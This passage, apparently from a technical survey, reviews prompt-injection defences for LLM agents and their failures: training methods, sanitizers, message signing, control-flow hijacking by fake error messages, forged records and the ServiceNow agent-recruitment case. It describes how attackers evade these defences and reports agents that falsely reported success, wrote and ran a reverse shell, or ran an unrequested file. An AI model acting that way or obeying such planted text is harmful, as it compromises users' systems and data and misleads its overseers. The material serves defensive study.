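Here π(good | x) is the probability that the model gives the good answer to the input x, and π₀ is the same probability before training. The function σ converts any number into one between 0 and 1, and β is a constant set to 0.1. The quantity shrinks as the good answer becomes more likely relative to the bad one, with each probability measured against its starting value. Nobody has to label anything by hand, because the bad answer is the correct answer to the task the planted instruction came from.

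The strongest optimized attack in the researchers' tests of SecAlign succeeded 1% of the time on a Mistral model and 8% on a Llama 3 model, compared with 27% and 45% for StruQ. The gradient attack in those tests searches for tokens that make the attacker's chosen output more probable. *May I have your Attention* (Pandya, Labunets and colleagues, 2025) describes a stronger attack, which searches for tokens that draw the model's attention (the internal weights that determine which earlier tokens it uses) towards the planted instruction. A model that attends only to that instruction has no competing instruction to follow. This attack succeeded 75% of the time against SecAlign's Mistral model and 57% against its Llama 3 model. The attacker needs full access to the model and must know the entire prompt, which Pandya and colleagues concede is often unrealistic.

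SecAlign also made agents much worse at completing tasks. In *Meta-SecAlign*, Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2025) applied it to Llama 3.3 70B, a much larger model, and the share of AgentDojo tasks the model completed fell from 59.8% to 6.2%. The planted instructions in SecAlign's training data always came last, so the model had learned to ignore the last instruction. In an agent's input, the last instruction can be the user's request, and the model answered it with an empty message.

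Meta-SecAlign puts about half of the planted instructions at the start of the data instead. It also trains the model on its own answers rather than those of an outdated model. With both changes, the model completed 84.5% of AgentDojo tasks, more than the undefended model did, though the other models tested did not show this improvement. The success rate of fixed attacks fell from 14.7% to 1.9%. When asked to rephrase imperative sentences without carrying them out, the model did so correctly 78.9% of the time, up from 19.8%.

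Nasr and colleagues ran their adaptive search against Meta-SecAlign on the same benchmark and succeeded in 96% of cases. They compare this result to earlier work on image classifiers, where training on attacks prepared in advance also failed against new ones. Those classifiers gained meaningful protection only when training kept generating new attacks against the model as it changed.

### Ranking the channels

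StruQ has two channels, but a commercial model receives text from more than two kinds of source. OpenAI's *The Instruction Hierarchy* (2024) compares a language model to an operating system that runs every program with full privileges. It proposes ranking the sources and training the model to follow the higher-ranked one when instructions conflict. OpenAI now ranks system messages first, then developer messages, user messages and tool output, and reports that training on such conflicts makes models more robust to injections in tool output. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) extends the idea to five levels and penalizes the model more for serious violations.

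Commercial models may not have learned to treat tool output as data. In *Meta-SecAlign*, Chen and colleagues placed injections in the output of a dummy tool and tried them on GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro. On AgentDojo, where the planted requests do harm, attacks succeeded 0.2% of the time against GPT-5 and 2.3% against Gemini 3 Pro. On SEP, a benchmark that plants an unrelated and usually harmless instruction in the data, the rates were 52.6% and 74.6%, compared with 4.0% for the Meta-SecAlign model. One possible explanation is that the commercial models recognize suspicious requests but still follow innocent-looking ones wherever they appear. If so, an injection that reads like an office note would be more likely to succeed than one that looks like theft.

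### Giving data a different internal form

*ASIDE* (Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues, 2025) changes the model's input layer instead of adding headings. A model first converts each token into an *embedding*, a list of numbers. Normally the word "send" has the same embedding in an instruction as in an invoice. ASIDE splits the embedding of every data token into pairs of numbers and rotates each pair by 90 degrees, so that (*a*, *b*) becomes (−*b*, *a*). The rotation adds no parameters, and the model then needs only ordinary training to adapt to it.

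ASIDE's rotation does what datamarking was meant to do. It marks all untrusted text, and an attacker can't forge or remove the mark because the software applies it after the text arrives. Zverev and colleagues found that a simple classifier could tell instructions from data perfectly at the first layer of an ASIDE model, whereas ordinary models needed several layers of processing. When they gave planted instructions the embeddings of real ones, the model followed them almost twice as often, so the rotation itself accounted for some of the resistance.

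The resistance was still modest. Averaged over six models, ASIDE cut the success rate of injections in BIPIA's text tasks from 14.7% to 4.9%, but on one set of attacks from StruQ the rate fell only from 45% to 36%. The models had seen no attacks in training, so these figures show the effect of the rotation alone. However, the tests used fixed attacks and single exchanges with clear roles. The software guarantees that the model receives the label, but the model's response to it is still learned.

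Another approach trains the model's internal activity directly. *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training* (Shah, Brinkmann and Angell, 2026) gives a model the same prompt with and without an injection, and trains it so that its activations match at the last few tokens before it starts to answer. On gpt-oss-20b, this did worse than training on the model's outputs against some fixed attacks (29.6% of attacks succeeded, compared with 4.4%), but better against an attacker trained on the defended model (37.0%, compared with 57.4%). Neither method held up on a small Gemma 4 model.

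### Whether more attacks make better training

Developers' own figures for current models, such as Anthropic's for Claude Opus 5, are much lower than these. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports that GPT-5.6 resisted direct injection better in OpenAI's tests, but still recommends that ordinary code check every tool call. Success rates also depend on the attacker. *PISmith* (2026) uses reinforcement learning to train a model to write injections. That model reached a success rate of 95% against GPT-5-nano, a small OpenAI model on which all the fixed attacks had failed.

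Developers use tools of this kind to collect successful attacks and then train the agent to resist them. Zorz, in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (November 2026), reported that agents trained on a larger collection were easier to hijack. In *PIPETTE*, the research behind that report, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran PISmith and an older tool, RL-Hammer, against the same small model on 560 practice tasks. PISmith hijacked 69% of the tasks and produced 7,132 successful texts, while RL-Hammer hijacked 33% and produced 4,282. The researchers repeated this with a second model, trained both models on each collection in two ways, and tested the trained models against three new attacks. The table shows how many of 40 tasks the most successful new attack hijacked in each case.

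| Model and training method | Trained on RL-Hammer's attacks | Trained on PISmith's attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, reinforcement learning | 11 | 19 |
| Llama-8B, reinforcement learning | 10 | 11 |
| Llama-8B, imitation of correct actions | 6 | 8 |
| Qwen3-4B, imitation of correct actions | 6 | 5 |

Only the first row shows a large difference, and the differences in the others could easily be due to chance. The experiment also compares two training collections, not trained agents with untrained ones. According to Zorz, the researchers chose the 40 tasks because simple attacks had already succeeded on them against the unprotected Qwen3-4B, so both collections evidently helped that model. The experiment does show that a developer can't prove an agent is safer just by citing the thousands of attacks used to train it.

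He and colleagues suspect that the tools find one trick, such as pretending that the user's task is finished, and then reword it. Both tools encourage variety, but they measure it by differences in wording, so RL-Hammer can satisfy the measure by changing capital letters or adding irrelevant text. PIPETTE, the researchers' own system, has a language model describe how each attack works and gives the attacking tool a bonus for a method it has not used before.

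Agents trained on PIPETTE's attacks followed injected instructions on at most 10% of the 40 tasks, even when the attacker could revise each injection about 250 times. This is the best result for any of the trained defences against an adaptive attacker, though Nasr and colleagues allowed their search up to 800 queries. Qwen3-4B also completed 65% of ordinary tasks after training, up from 62%.

### Where a colleague's message belongs

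All of these methods need the surrounding software to separate trusted text from untrusted text. In *Meta-SecAlign*, Chen and colleagues state that their defence cannot protect an agent that has to work out for itself which part of its input to follow. The email agent in the invoice example has to do this because its message mixes a task with a pasted report.

Putting the whole message in the data channel doesn't work, because a well-trained agent would then ignore the task it contains. If the message goes in the instruction channel instead, the training helps the attacker, because the agent has learned to follow what it finds there.

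He, Chen and colleagues (2026) show in *When Context Gets Root* how much the choice of channel matters. They had GPT-5.5, running in the coding agent Codex, read a file containing a request to start a program with an obvious backdoor. The model inspected the program and refused. When the main agent instead passed the request to a subagent, Codex delivered it as a user message, and the same model started the program. Across six coding agents, attacks that moved from tool output to a user message in this way succeeded 97.3% of the time on average.

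In this attack, the software labels the planted text as the user's, so the subagent makes no error about roles when it treats the text that way. Training it to follow the ranking more closely would not help, and might make it more likely to follow the planted request.

Published specifications mostly assign authority to a message by its position. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) sets out a chain of command that gives every instruction an authority level. Tool output has no authority by default, so the reader agent's report has no authority to instruct the orchestrator. But when software like Codex's delivers the orchestrator's task to a subagent as a user message, everything in that message has a user's authority. Anthropic's constitution has a similar effect because it treats an orchestrator as the operator or user of its subagents.

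Anthropic's ranking is explicitly not strict, so a model has some room to question an odd request. The email agent would have little reason to question one, because its job is to search the mailbox and send files. Under the constitution, an operator can raise a user's permissions only as far as the operator's own. A similar limit on forwarded text would need a record of where the text came from, which the pasted report lacks.

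A developer could also split the message, with the orchestrator putting the task in one field and the report in another, and the software sending each through its own channel. Meta-SecAlign's training would then apply to the report as intended. However, the orchestrator has already read the report when it writes the task. If it writes "send accounts the summary, and send the supplier the payments list", it has put the planted request in the task field in its own words. Ruling that out requires the software around the models, rather than their training, to keep the report away from the model that writes the task.

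## Sanitizers that delete instructions from messages

A website that lets visitors format their comments runs each one through an HTML sanitizer, which parses the text, keeps the tags on an allow-list and deletes the rest, including any scripts. Escaping everything visitors type would stop bold text and links from working. The counterpart for agents is a model that deletes the instructions from a message and keeps everything else. In the invoice report, it could delete the "note from the supplier" and leave the amount and the due date, whereas a detector that only blocks would withhold the whole report from the orchestrator.

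An HTML sanitizer can recognize a script by its tag, but instructions written in English have no such tag, so a sanitizer for agents needs another rule for what to delete. Three systems from October 2025 take different approaches to this.

### Rules for what to delete

*CommandSans* (Das, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, 2025) deletes any words addressed to an AI system, malicious or not. It follows the principle that data should not contain executable instructions, so the sanitizer does not have to judge an author's intentions. In one training example, an email asks its recipient, John, to post an application and make a payment, then asks "my email assistant" to forward bank statements. Only the request to the assistant counts as an instruction.

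The researchers had GPT-4 mark the instructions in 4,000 samples from two public datasets, neither of which contained attacks. They then trained a small classifier, with 279 million parameters, to label each token as part of an instruction or not. For an extended version, they added 5,431 artificial tool outputs containing injections to the training data. They deliberately used a classifier too simple to follow instructions. GPT-4 would have been a riskier sanitizer, because a hidden line telling it to skip certain tags made it return a hostile email unmarked.

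*Defending Against Prompt Injection with DataFilter* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a filter that uses the user's request to guide what it deletes. The researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B to read the request and the untrusted text together and write out a clean copy of the text. The training data came from about 19,000 ordinary requests with accompanying texts. The model saw each text unchanged and also with an instruction from another request inserted in three different styles. The correct output was always the text without the inserted instruction. The researchers cut some texts short because early versions of the model tended to invent an ending after deleting something.

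An experimental filter that was not given the user's request stopped every fixed attack on AgentDojo. It did so by deleting everything that looked like an instruction, including many harmless sentences.

In *Indirect Prompt Injections*, Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4o as a sanitizer without training it. They gave it the user's request and a tool's output, and prompted it to remove any injection that asked for something unrelated to the request. GPT-4o returned a rewritten output and a short explanation of what it had removed.

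### Fixed attacks, utility and cost

All three teams tested their sanitizers on AgentDojo with GPT-4o as the agent's model. The table shows each result first without the sanitizer and then with it. The CommandSans results are for its extended version.

| | CommandSans | DataFilter | Bhagwatkar and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success of fixed attack | 34.7%, 3.5% | 42.5%, 0.0% | 57.7%, 0.0% |
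| Tasks completed, no attack | 69%, 77% | 81%, 79% | 83%, 74% |
| Tasks completed under attack | 47%, 64% | 46%, 72% | 50%, 69% |

The undefended agent's results differ too much between studies to rank the sanitizers from the table. A comparison within one study is more informative. Das and colleagues trained a similar classifier to delete only malicious injections instead of everything addressed to an AI, and attacks still succeeded 21.9% of the time. The simpler rule, to delete everything addressed to an AI, seems easier to learn, although the two classifiers also had different training data.

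CommandSans removes only instructions addressed to an AI model. AgentDojo suits that rule unusually well, because the attack in this test addresses the model by name. The EchoLeak email was written as if to the employee, and CommandSans leaves such sentences alone by design. It also leaves in any harmful content that accompanies an instruction. On BIPIA's questions about computer code, the original version lowered the attack success rate only from 35.5% to 35.0%, because it deleted the sentence about the malicious code but left the code in the text.

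DataFilter makes a different kind of mistake. In AgentDojo's bill-paying task, one attack adds an order to transfer $30,000 to another account. The filter left the order in, since a bill is expected to contain a payment order. In another task, the filter deleted cooking steps from a recipe collection, apparently because they read like commands. This did no harm because the user wanted only a list of ingredients, but someone who asked how to cook the dish would have lost part of the recipe.

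Wang and colleagues estimate that DataFilter adds about half a second and $0.0004 to each task for an agent running on GPT-4o. Calling GPT-4o to sanitize every tool output is slower. In Bhagwatkar and colleagues' tests, AgentDojo's ordinary tasks took 1,697 seconds in total with their sanitizer and 511 without it.

Their sanitizer may also reduce utility more than the table indicates. In a fuller set of results in the same paper, the agent completed 68% of tasks, and its completion rate in the Slack suite fell from 92% to 60%. Bhagwatkar and colleagues examined nine tasks that the agent completed less often with the sanitizer. They attribute two to the sanitizer's deletions and seven to the agent's mistakes. But the agent made those mistakes less often when it read the original text, so the rewriting may have contributed to them.

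### Attackers who know about the sanitizer

To test CommandSans, Das and colleagues asked expert attackers to send one email to an agent that would then summarize the inbox. The attackers had the source code, though not the trained model, and could see which words the sanitizer had removed from each attempt. They succeeded in 34% of attempts without the sanitizer and 2.8% with it. Most of the attacks that succeeded against the sanitizer split words with punctuation, so the classifier missed them but the agent could still read them. Retraining with random characters in the text stopped those attacks, but not one that presented the attacker's goal as a set of compliance rules, without a direct order to the agent. The researchers did not search for attacks automatically.

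DataFilter has faced a harder test. Handwritten attacks addressed to the filter itself all failed on AgentDojo. Wang and colleagues then used an automated search developed by Nasr and colleagues, which succeeded in 83% of cases, compared with 100% without a defence. The successful texts often presented the attacker's instruction as a necessary step in the user's task. DataFilter keeps whatever seems relevant to that task, so an attacker who knows this can write instructions that seem relevant.

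Bhagwatkar and colleagues attacked their sanitizer in three stages on the Slack suite, moving to the next stage only when the previous one had failed.

| Stage | Additional successes |
|---|---|
| Standard AgentDojo attack | 0% |
| Seven templates that disguise the request as a routine note or trusted information | 12.5% |
| A language model that knows the defence and revises the text over ten rounds | 17.5% |
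| Total | 30% |

The paper states that the sanitizer let through an appreciable share of attacks only in the last stage, when the attacker knew the defence. Its own figures contradict this, because the templates had already succeeded in one in eight cases without any feedback from the sanitizer.

In one successful attack from the last stage, a web page contained an obvious injection next to a second request labelled as coming from a verified user. The sanitizer deleted the first and kept the second, explaining that the label appeared legitimate. Anyone who can edit the page can type such a label. In a separate experiment, the researchers wrote an attack in Braille characters. GPT-4o reported removing the Braille but had translated it into English, and the agent then made the hotel booking the attacker wanted.

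The total of 30% isn't directly comparable with DataFilter's 83%, because it came from ten rounds of revision, a weaker attack than the search of up to 800 queries used against DataFilter. Both studies also tested PromptArmor, a similar filter, which allows a rough comparison. PromptArmor let through 75.5% of attacks in the three-stage test and 93% in the search. The sanitizer of Bhagwatkar and colleagues is therefore probably stronger than PromptArmor, but the search would probably get past it more than 30% of the time.

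*PISanitizer* (2025) takes the opposite approach to CommandSans. It tells an instruction-following model to obey any instruction in the text, then deletes the words that draw the model's attention. An attacker could plant an order to ignore the sanitizer, but the model must pay attention to that order to obey it, which exposes the order to deletion. The method held up in its developers' own adaptive tests. However, it should find legitimate instructions just as easily as planted ones, so it cannot distinguish the ones to keep.

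### Six agents and fourteen routes

These tests all put the sanitizer between a tool and an agent. Paul and Nandy (2026), in *Beyond Single-Model Injection*, also put one at every boundary between agents. Their system analyses company filings and has an orchestrator and five specialists, which retrieve documents, run code, analyse data, check compliance and write the output. They defined 14 routes of attack in four categories:

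- *Direct* attacks come through the user's input (three routes).
- *Tool-borne* attacks come through documents, data services and tool descriptions (four routes).
- *Between agents*, one agent's message may carry instructions, imitate a system message, request work outside the normal chain, or be so long that it pushes the receiver's own instructions out of its input (four routes).
- *Cascading* attacks make the orchestrator misdirect tasks, corrupt the combined result or keep a compromised job running (three routes).

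The researchers wrote 50 attack texts for each route and tried them on GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B, all from 2024. They report the highest success rate among the three models. The baseline system's only defence was warnings in the agents' prompts.

| Defence | Direct | Tool-borne | Between agents | Cascading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 19% | 43% | 31% | 28% |
| Message signing | 19% | 43% | 2.8% | 18% |
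| Boundary sanitizing | 8.4% | 9.5% | 31% | 22% |
| Tools limited by role | 19% | 34% | 31% | 16% |
| Anomaly detection | 14% | 38% | 24% | 4.5% |
| All four | 3.8% | 4.6% | 1.2% | 3.4% |

The sanitizer checks that a message has the expected structure, uses a small classifier to look for instructions, and limits the message's length. It cut attacks delivered through tools by more than three quarters. But Paul and Nandy used the same attack texts against every defence, and they acknowledge that adaptive attackers may do better.

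Sanitizing messages between agents made no difference, which is odd because the length limit is meant to stop very long messages. Attacks using such messages succeeded 28% of the time at baseline, so the limit should have lowered the average at least a little. The paper does not explain the result. The sanitizer may not have processed those messages in the test, or the attack texts may have been short enough to pass.

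Paul and Nandy also miscalculate the overall success rate with all four defences. They give 4.2%, but their results for the 14 routes average 3.2%, so the error makes the defences look slightly worse than they were. The 2.8% for signing is harder to reconcile with the method, because four routes with 50 texts each make 200 attempts, and 2.8% of 200 is 5.6, which is not a whole number.

The results include no utility figure. The sanitizer's classifier wrongly flags 2.3% of harmless messages, and the researchers' example of a typical job has 15 messages between agents. If the errors are independent, the sanitizer would interfere with about 29% of legitimate jobs of that length. *Toward Trustworthy Agentic AI* (Syed, Abdel Moaty and Almutairi, 2025) also proposes sanitizing every message between agents, and reports 94% detection accuracy but no tests against adaptive attacks.

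### What a signature proves

Message signing has by far the best result between agents. Each agent signs every message it sends with a secret key, so the receiver can check that the holder of that key sent exactly those words. Paul and Nandy also attach a record of the agents that contributed to the message, and have receivers set aside anything unsigned. They argue that this blocks three of the four routes between agents because an injected instruction cannot forge a signature.

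But the attack does not require forgery. In the first of those routes, as the researchers define it, a compromised agent puts the hostile instructions in its own output, which it signs as usual. In the invoice example, the reader agent would sign its report and the orchestrator would sign the task for the email agent. Both signatures would be valid, and both messages would contain the planted request. Under the threat model, the attacker controls only the content the agents read, not the agents, so every hostile message comes from a genuine sender.

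The reported 2.8% is also too low for the explanation given. Paul and Nandy do not claim that signing stops the very long messages. If those still succeeded 28% of the time and the other three routes never did, the average would be 7%. One possible explanation is that the researchers inserted their attack texts directly into the channel instead of having a deceived agent send them. The texts would then have arrived unsigned, and the receivers would have set them aside. That would show that signing stops an outsider who can write to the channel, which is a real threat but a different one from a deceived agent.

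Signing would not have helped in the experiment by He and colleagues, in which a main agent passed a planted request to a subagent as a user message, because the main agent did write that message. The planted text had also told the main agent to include a statement accepting the risk. An automated reviewer then rated the subagent's action as high-risk but allowed it because "the user explicitly approved this exact action".

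The record of contributors could be more useful than the signature, because a receiver could use it to refuse any instruction derived from an outside document. Paul and Nandy describe no such rule, and a simple version would block too much. The orchestrator writes the email agent's task after reading the report, so the whole task would count as derived from the PDF.

### Deleting instructions from a task

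A sanitizer for tool outputs can assume that most instructions it finds don't belong there, although this is already doubtful for some tools. In *No More, No Less*, Mavali, Pape and colleagues (2026) built 89 tasks for agents that use a computer's command line. Each task depends on an instruction in a file or a program's output, which also contains an irrelevant instruction. Agents running on GPT-5.5 completed the task 85% of the time when they saw the necessary instruction, but resisted the irrelevant one only 27% of the time. For Claude Opus 4.7, the figures were 77% and 94%. The researchers also tested six defences against injection, and those that stopped agents from following the irrelevant instruction mostly stopped them from using the necessary one too.

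The assumption fails completely for a delegated task, which is *supposed* to be an instruction. If CommandSans processed the orchestrator's message to the email agent, it would have to delete the entire task, because every word is addressed to an AI system. (Its developers intended it only for tool outputs.)

A sanitizer that compares a message with a trusted request would, like a detector, have to use the employee's original words, because the orchestrator's task already contains the planted instruction. But an orchestrator often adds steps that the user never mentioned. It might ask the email agent to find the supplier's earlier invoices and compare the bank details, and a sanitizer that relied only on the employee's words could delete this useful precaution.

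The task might include the sentence "Send the payments list to the auditor." This is legitimate if it came from the employee and an attack if it came from the PDF. A sanitizer that checks only the words has to treat both cases the same way, so it will get one of them wrong. *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks* (2026) makes the same point in its definitions: "A message is not inherently an instruction or data." The sanitizer therefore needs information about who is making the request and why.

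Xu, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Policy-Backed Selective Regeneration under Tainted Inter-Agent Communication*, avoid the choice by separating what a message says from what it can authorize. In their example, one agent sends another the technical specification for a program, and an attacker adds an order to transmit the program's results elsewhere. The receiving agent may read all of it. Software outside the models then checks the finished program before releasing it:

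```
effects(program) ⊆ authorized(user's task, trusted records, policy)
```

The program may do only what the right-hand side permits. The message does not appear there, so nothing written in it can add a permission. The guarantee depends on the software finding every effect, and the software treats any effect it can't identify as unauthorized.

If the program fails the check, the system discards it, along with everything in the message except the facts that match its trusted records. The agent then starts again from those facts. In the researchers' tests, retrying with the original message still in view often reproduced the violation, and dropping the whole message could remove information the agent needed.

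This recovery method works only when the trusted records already contain the facts. That is realistic for a technical specification but not for a new invoice, whose amount and due date may exist only in the PDF. The check on effects does not have this limitation. *DelegateGuard* (2026) applies a similar check to delegated agents by requiring a monitor outside the model to approve each email, upload or further delegation before it goes ahead. In the invoice example, the email agent's permission could be limited to one message to the accounts department, so the monitor would block the second email. The monitor, like a list of approved recipients, would still let through a false amount in the summary. A sanitizer would also miss it, because it contains no instruction.

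## False status reports between agents: control-flow hijacking and ServiceNow

A false amount on an invoice misleads whoever reads it, but a false status report can also change what a multi-agent system does next. If the reader agent reports that a file won't open, the orchestrator looks for another way to open it. An attacker who can fake that report can influence which way the orchestrator chooses.

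*Multi-Agent Systems Execute Arbitrary Malicious Code* (Triedman, Jha and Shmatikov, 2025) divides what agents tell each other into *data*, the requested content, and *metadata*, such as error messages, status reports and progress updates. The orchestrator relies on the metadata to pick the next agent. *Control-flow hijacking* is an attack that fakes metadata to change which agents are called and in what order.

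### How a fake error gets a file executed

In the basic case, a user asks the system to show what is in a text file, perhaps one saved from an email.

1. The orchestrator asks a file-reading agent to open the file.
2. The file opens normally. Its text imitates a security error, according to which nobody can view the contents without first running the file as a program. Below the fake error is a malicious program.
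3. The reading agent takes the text for a real error and reports it.
4. The orchestrator still has a task to finish, so it asks the agent that runs code to run the file.

The reading agent has no dangerous tool and has passed on what it saw. The orchestrator has tried something else after a failure, as people want it to. Triedman and colleagues call the reading agent a confused deputy because its report makes an outsider's text look like the agent's own finding.

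The fake error in the paper's example includes an instruction to run the file, and one version gives the exact command. A sanitizer might therefore catch it, although Triedman and colleagues didn't test any sanitizers. Unlike a cruder injection, the error presents the attacker's goal as the way to finish the user's task, much like the texts that got past detectors in tests by Nasr and colleagues.

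### Results on AutoGen, CrewAI and MetaGPT

Triedman and colleagues tested three open-source frameworks for building multi-agent systems, with settings close to the defaults. AutoGen, one of the three, offers several ways to choose the next agent. Magentic-One uses an orchestrator that keeps a written list of tasks, Selector uses an orchestrator without a list, and round robin gives each agent a turn in a fixed order.

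The malicious program was a *reverse shell*, which connects the victim's computer to the attacker's and lets the attacker type commands on it. The researchers wrote it in Python and did not disguise it. They altered the code-running agent so that it recorded an attempt to run the program instead of running it. In the main test, a web page led the system to download a file and then run it. The researchers tested each of three styles of fake error with each of two wordings of the user's request ten times, for a total of 60 runs per combination of system and model.

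| System | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Gemini 1.5 Flash | Earlier injection texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoGen, Magentic-One | 58% | 88% | 88% | 33% | 0% |
| AutoGen, Selector | 65% | 98% | 78% | 38% | Not reported |
| AutoGen, round robin | 73% | 100% | 73% | 60% | 1% |
| CrewAI | 62% | 43% | Not tested | Not tested | 0% |
| MetaGPT | 90% | 88% | 14% | 2% | 0% |

The paper gives average success rates of 45% to 64% for malicious web pages, but its figures for each model average between 49% and 77%. Triedman and colleagues seem to have swapped AutoGen's averages for web pages and local files.

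The attack worked even with round robin, where no orchestrator chooses which agent goes next. Presumably the code-running agent read the fake error in the shared history and acted on it when its turn came. The attack also succeeded about 30% of the time on AutoGen when the web page was given as a screenshot, with no extractable text. A text sanitizer would have had nothing to process until an agent read the image and described it.

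When a user openly asked for the same kind of malicious program, GPT-4o refused 72% of the time and never ran one. The two Gemini models never refused. GPT-4o was therefore cautious about the open request but not about a file that seemed to need running.

The near-zero success rate for earlier injection texts doesn't show that ordinary injection fails against multi-agent systems, because Triedman and colleagues tried only three templates, with an obviously harmful goal. Fixed injections often succeeded against GPT-4o on AgentDojo, where the attacker's goals tend to be less alarming. The results do show that the fake errors worked much better than those three templates.

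### When one agent refuses

Some systems ran the malicious program after one of their agents objected to it. In one AutoGen run, the coding agent refused to write harmful code. The file-reading agent then wrote its own reverse shell, with a comment warning people not to execute it, and the code-running agent executed it. In several CrewAI runs, the coding agent recognized the program as malicious and put warnings in the code, but reported success to the orchestrator, which ordered it to run the code.

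In those CrewAI runs, the coding agent gave a false status report that no attacker had written. The warning stayed in the data while the metadata indicated no problem, so the orchestrator carried on. In another run, AutoGen finished describing a harmless file, explored the folder unprompted, found an attack file that nobody had asked about, and ran it.

### Tests on later models

The models in those experiments all date from 2024. Later studies tested newer models but used different attacks, so none is an exact replication. *The Dark Side of LLMs* (2025) reports that every model tested ran a malicious command when another agent asked it to, without any further deception.

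In *OMNI-LEAK*, Naik, Culligan and colleagues (2026) built a system much like the one in the invoice example, with an orchestrator, a database agent and an agent that sends email. The database had a public table and a private one that held employees' social security numbers. Software let the database agent read the private table only when a user with the right privileges was asking. An attacker without those privileges put text in the public table and waited for a privileged user to ask about related data. The database agent then fetched the private numbers and got the orchestrator to have the email agent send them out.

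When the attacker didn't know the database's layout, GPT-4.1 mini leaked the numbers about once in 7 to 9 requests, Gemini 2.5 Flash once in 14 to 20, and GPT-4.1 once in 34 to 56. OpenAI's o4-mini and Claude Sonnet 4 never leaked them. Naik and colleagues point out that even one leak in 500 requests would expose a company of 100 people within five days, assuming each person makes one request a day that involves the planted text.

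When Claude Sonnet 4 was the orchestrator and the weaker GPT-4.1 mini ran the other agents, Sonnet 4 lost its protection and the system leaked once in every 6 to 16 requests. GPT-4.1 mini had paraphrased the planted text in a way that hid its purpose, so the suspicious wording that Sonnet 4 usually caught never reached it.

Naik and colleagues also compared a database agent working alone with the same agent behind an orchestrator. Here the attacker wanted the private data copied into the public table. GPT-4.1 did this once in 167 to 250 requests when working alone and once in 42 to 63 behind an orchestrator. Sonnet 4 never did it alone but sometimes did behind an orchestrator, while Gemini 2.5 Flash was slightly harder to attack behind one. Testing an agent alone is evidently a poor guide to how it will behave in a team, and can either overestimate or underestimate the risk.

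Malla and Siby (2026), in *From Monoliths to Swarms*, tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 4.6, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 on CrewAI. One of their attacks keeps agents handing the same job back and forth. A shopping agent visits a review site that asks for its role and tells it to involve a second agent. The second agent opens another page, which reports an unfinished item that only the first agent can clear, so the second agent hands the job back. The first agent is still waiting for an answer to its request, and CrewAI crashes.

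This attack succeeded 80% of the time on average against three of the four models. The fourth, Sonnet 4.6, resisted it and recognized the attack in 92% of trials. The attack doesn't work on an agent working alone, because it has no other agent to hand the job to. Across their tests, Malla and Siby found that security warnings in the agents' prompts cut one model's attack success rate from 100% to 8% but helped the others only modestly.

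### Forged records with no instruction in them

The planted texts in all these experiments still contained instructions. In *Only as Safe as the Weakest Agent*, Wang and Mannby (2026) used planted texts that contained none. They gave agents a folder of documents about invented people and events and asked simple questions, such as who designed a certain object. They put forged records that supported the wrong answer among the genuine ones. A careful reader could notice that each forgery was older than the record it supposedly corrected and lacked a reference line that all the genuine records had.

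They ran the test on two coding products, Claude Code and Codex. In each, a strong model either read the folder itself or delegated the reading to another agent. The table shows the number of wrong answers to 180 questions.

| Product and forgery | Strong model reads | Weaker model reads alone | Strong model delegates to weaker | Strong model delegates to its equal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, an archivist's note | 1 | 22 | 20 | 0 |
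| Claude Code, five documents | 1 | 136 | 75 | 0 |
| Codex, an archivist's note | 0 | 58 | 44 | 1 |
| Codex, five documents | 99 | Not tested | 122 | Not tested |

The strong models were Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, and the weaker ones were Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.6 Terra. When Wang and Mannby planted an explicit instruction instead of a forged record, both products resisted it. So defences against commands have improved, but they do little against a document that only contains a false statement.

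The last row complicates the paper's main claim. According to its abstract, strong models reading for themselves made almost no errors in over 1,000 trials, but that count excludes the forgeries that fooled them directly. One such forgery, a correction notice, misled GPT-5.6 Sol in 172 of 180 cases without delegation. Delegating to a weaker agent matters most for forgeries that the strong model would have caught.

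A summary can leave out the clues that expose a forgery, just as the reader agent's report leaves out that a sentence was in white text on a white background. Haiku's reports on the five documents mentioned the missing reference line in only 96 of 180 cases. Opus 5 accepted the false answer in 21 of those 96 cases, and in 54 of the 84 where the report didn't mention the missing line. But with the archivist's note, mentioning the flaw made no clear difference, so lost clues can't be the whole explanation.

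Wang and Mannby had also removed the Claude Code orchestrator's file tools to make it delegate. An orchestrator that kept them might have checked. A smaller test produced 15 errors in 40 questions. Telling the orchestrator to read the record itself reduced the errors to none, and warning it that the folder might be unreliable reduced them to one.

### ServiceNow's agents recruit each other

Companies use ServiceNow's software to run help desks, and its Now Assist product adds agents that can handle tickets. In November 2025, Aaron Costello of the security company AppOmni described how a user with few privileges could get these agents to reveal other people's tickets.

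Costello set up two of the agents that ServiceNow supplies and made them available only to an administrator. One read help-desk tickets and categorized them. The other could read, create and change records. Costello then created a user who could write tickets but not read anyone else's. As that user, Costello wrote in a new ticket that an agent could finish its task only by copying another ticket's description into the new one, and that it could ask other agents for help if it couldn't do this itself.

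When the administrator asked the first agent to categorize the ticket, it recruited the second, which copied the confidential text into the user's own ticket, where the user could read it. In other tests, Costello got the agents to make a user an administrator and to email records out. ServiceNow's injection protection was on during all of these tests.

Unlike the forged records, this text is an open instruction. It also makes a false claim about what the task requires. The system treated the false requirement as a real obstacle and looked for an agent that could overcome it.

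*Agent discovery*, the feature that let the first agent find the second, works without anyone having put the two agents in the same workflow. It depended on three default settings:

- Both of the language models that customers could choose for these conversations supported discovery.
- Agents published to the same chat channel automatically joined the same team, and members of a team could call each other.
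- Every published agent was discoverable unless someone changed the setting.

An administrator who published a ticket reader and a record editor to the same channel had therefore connected them, perhaps without knowing it.

### Whose privileges the second agent used

The Hacker News, like AppOmni, describes a harmless agent recruiting a more powerful one. The second agent had more powerful tools, but both agents used the administrator's privileges. According to ServiceNow's *Implement access control in Now Assist AI agents* (2025), an agent by default runs with the identity of whoever invoked it. If it calls another agent, the software checks whether that identity may invoke the second agent, and passes the identity on.

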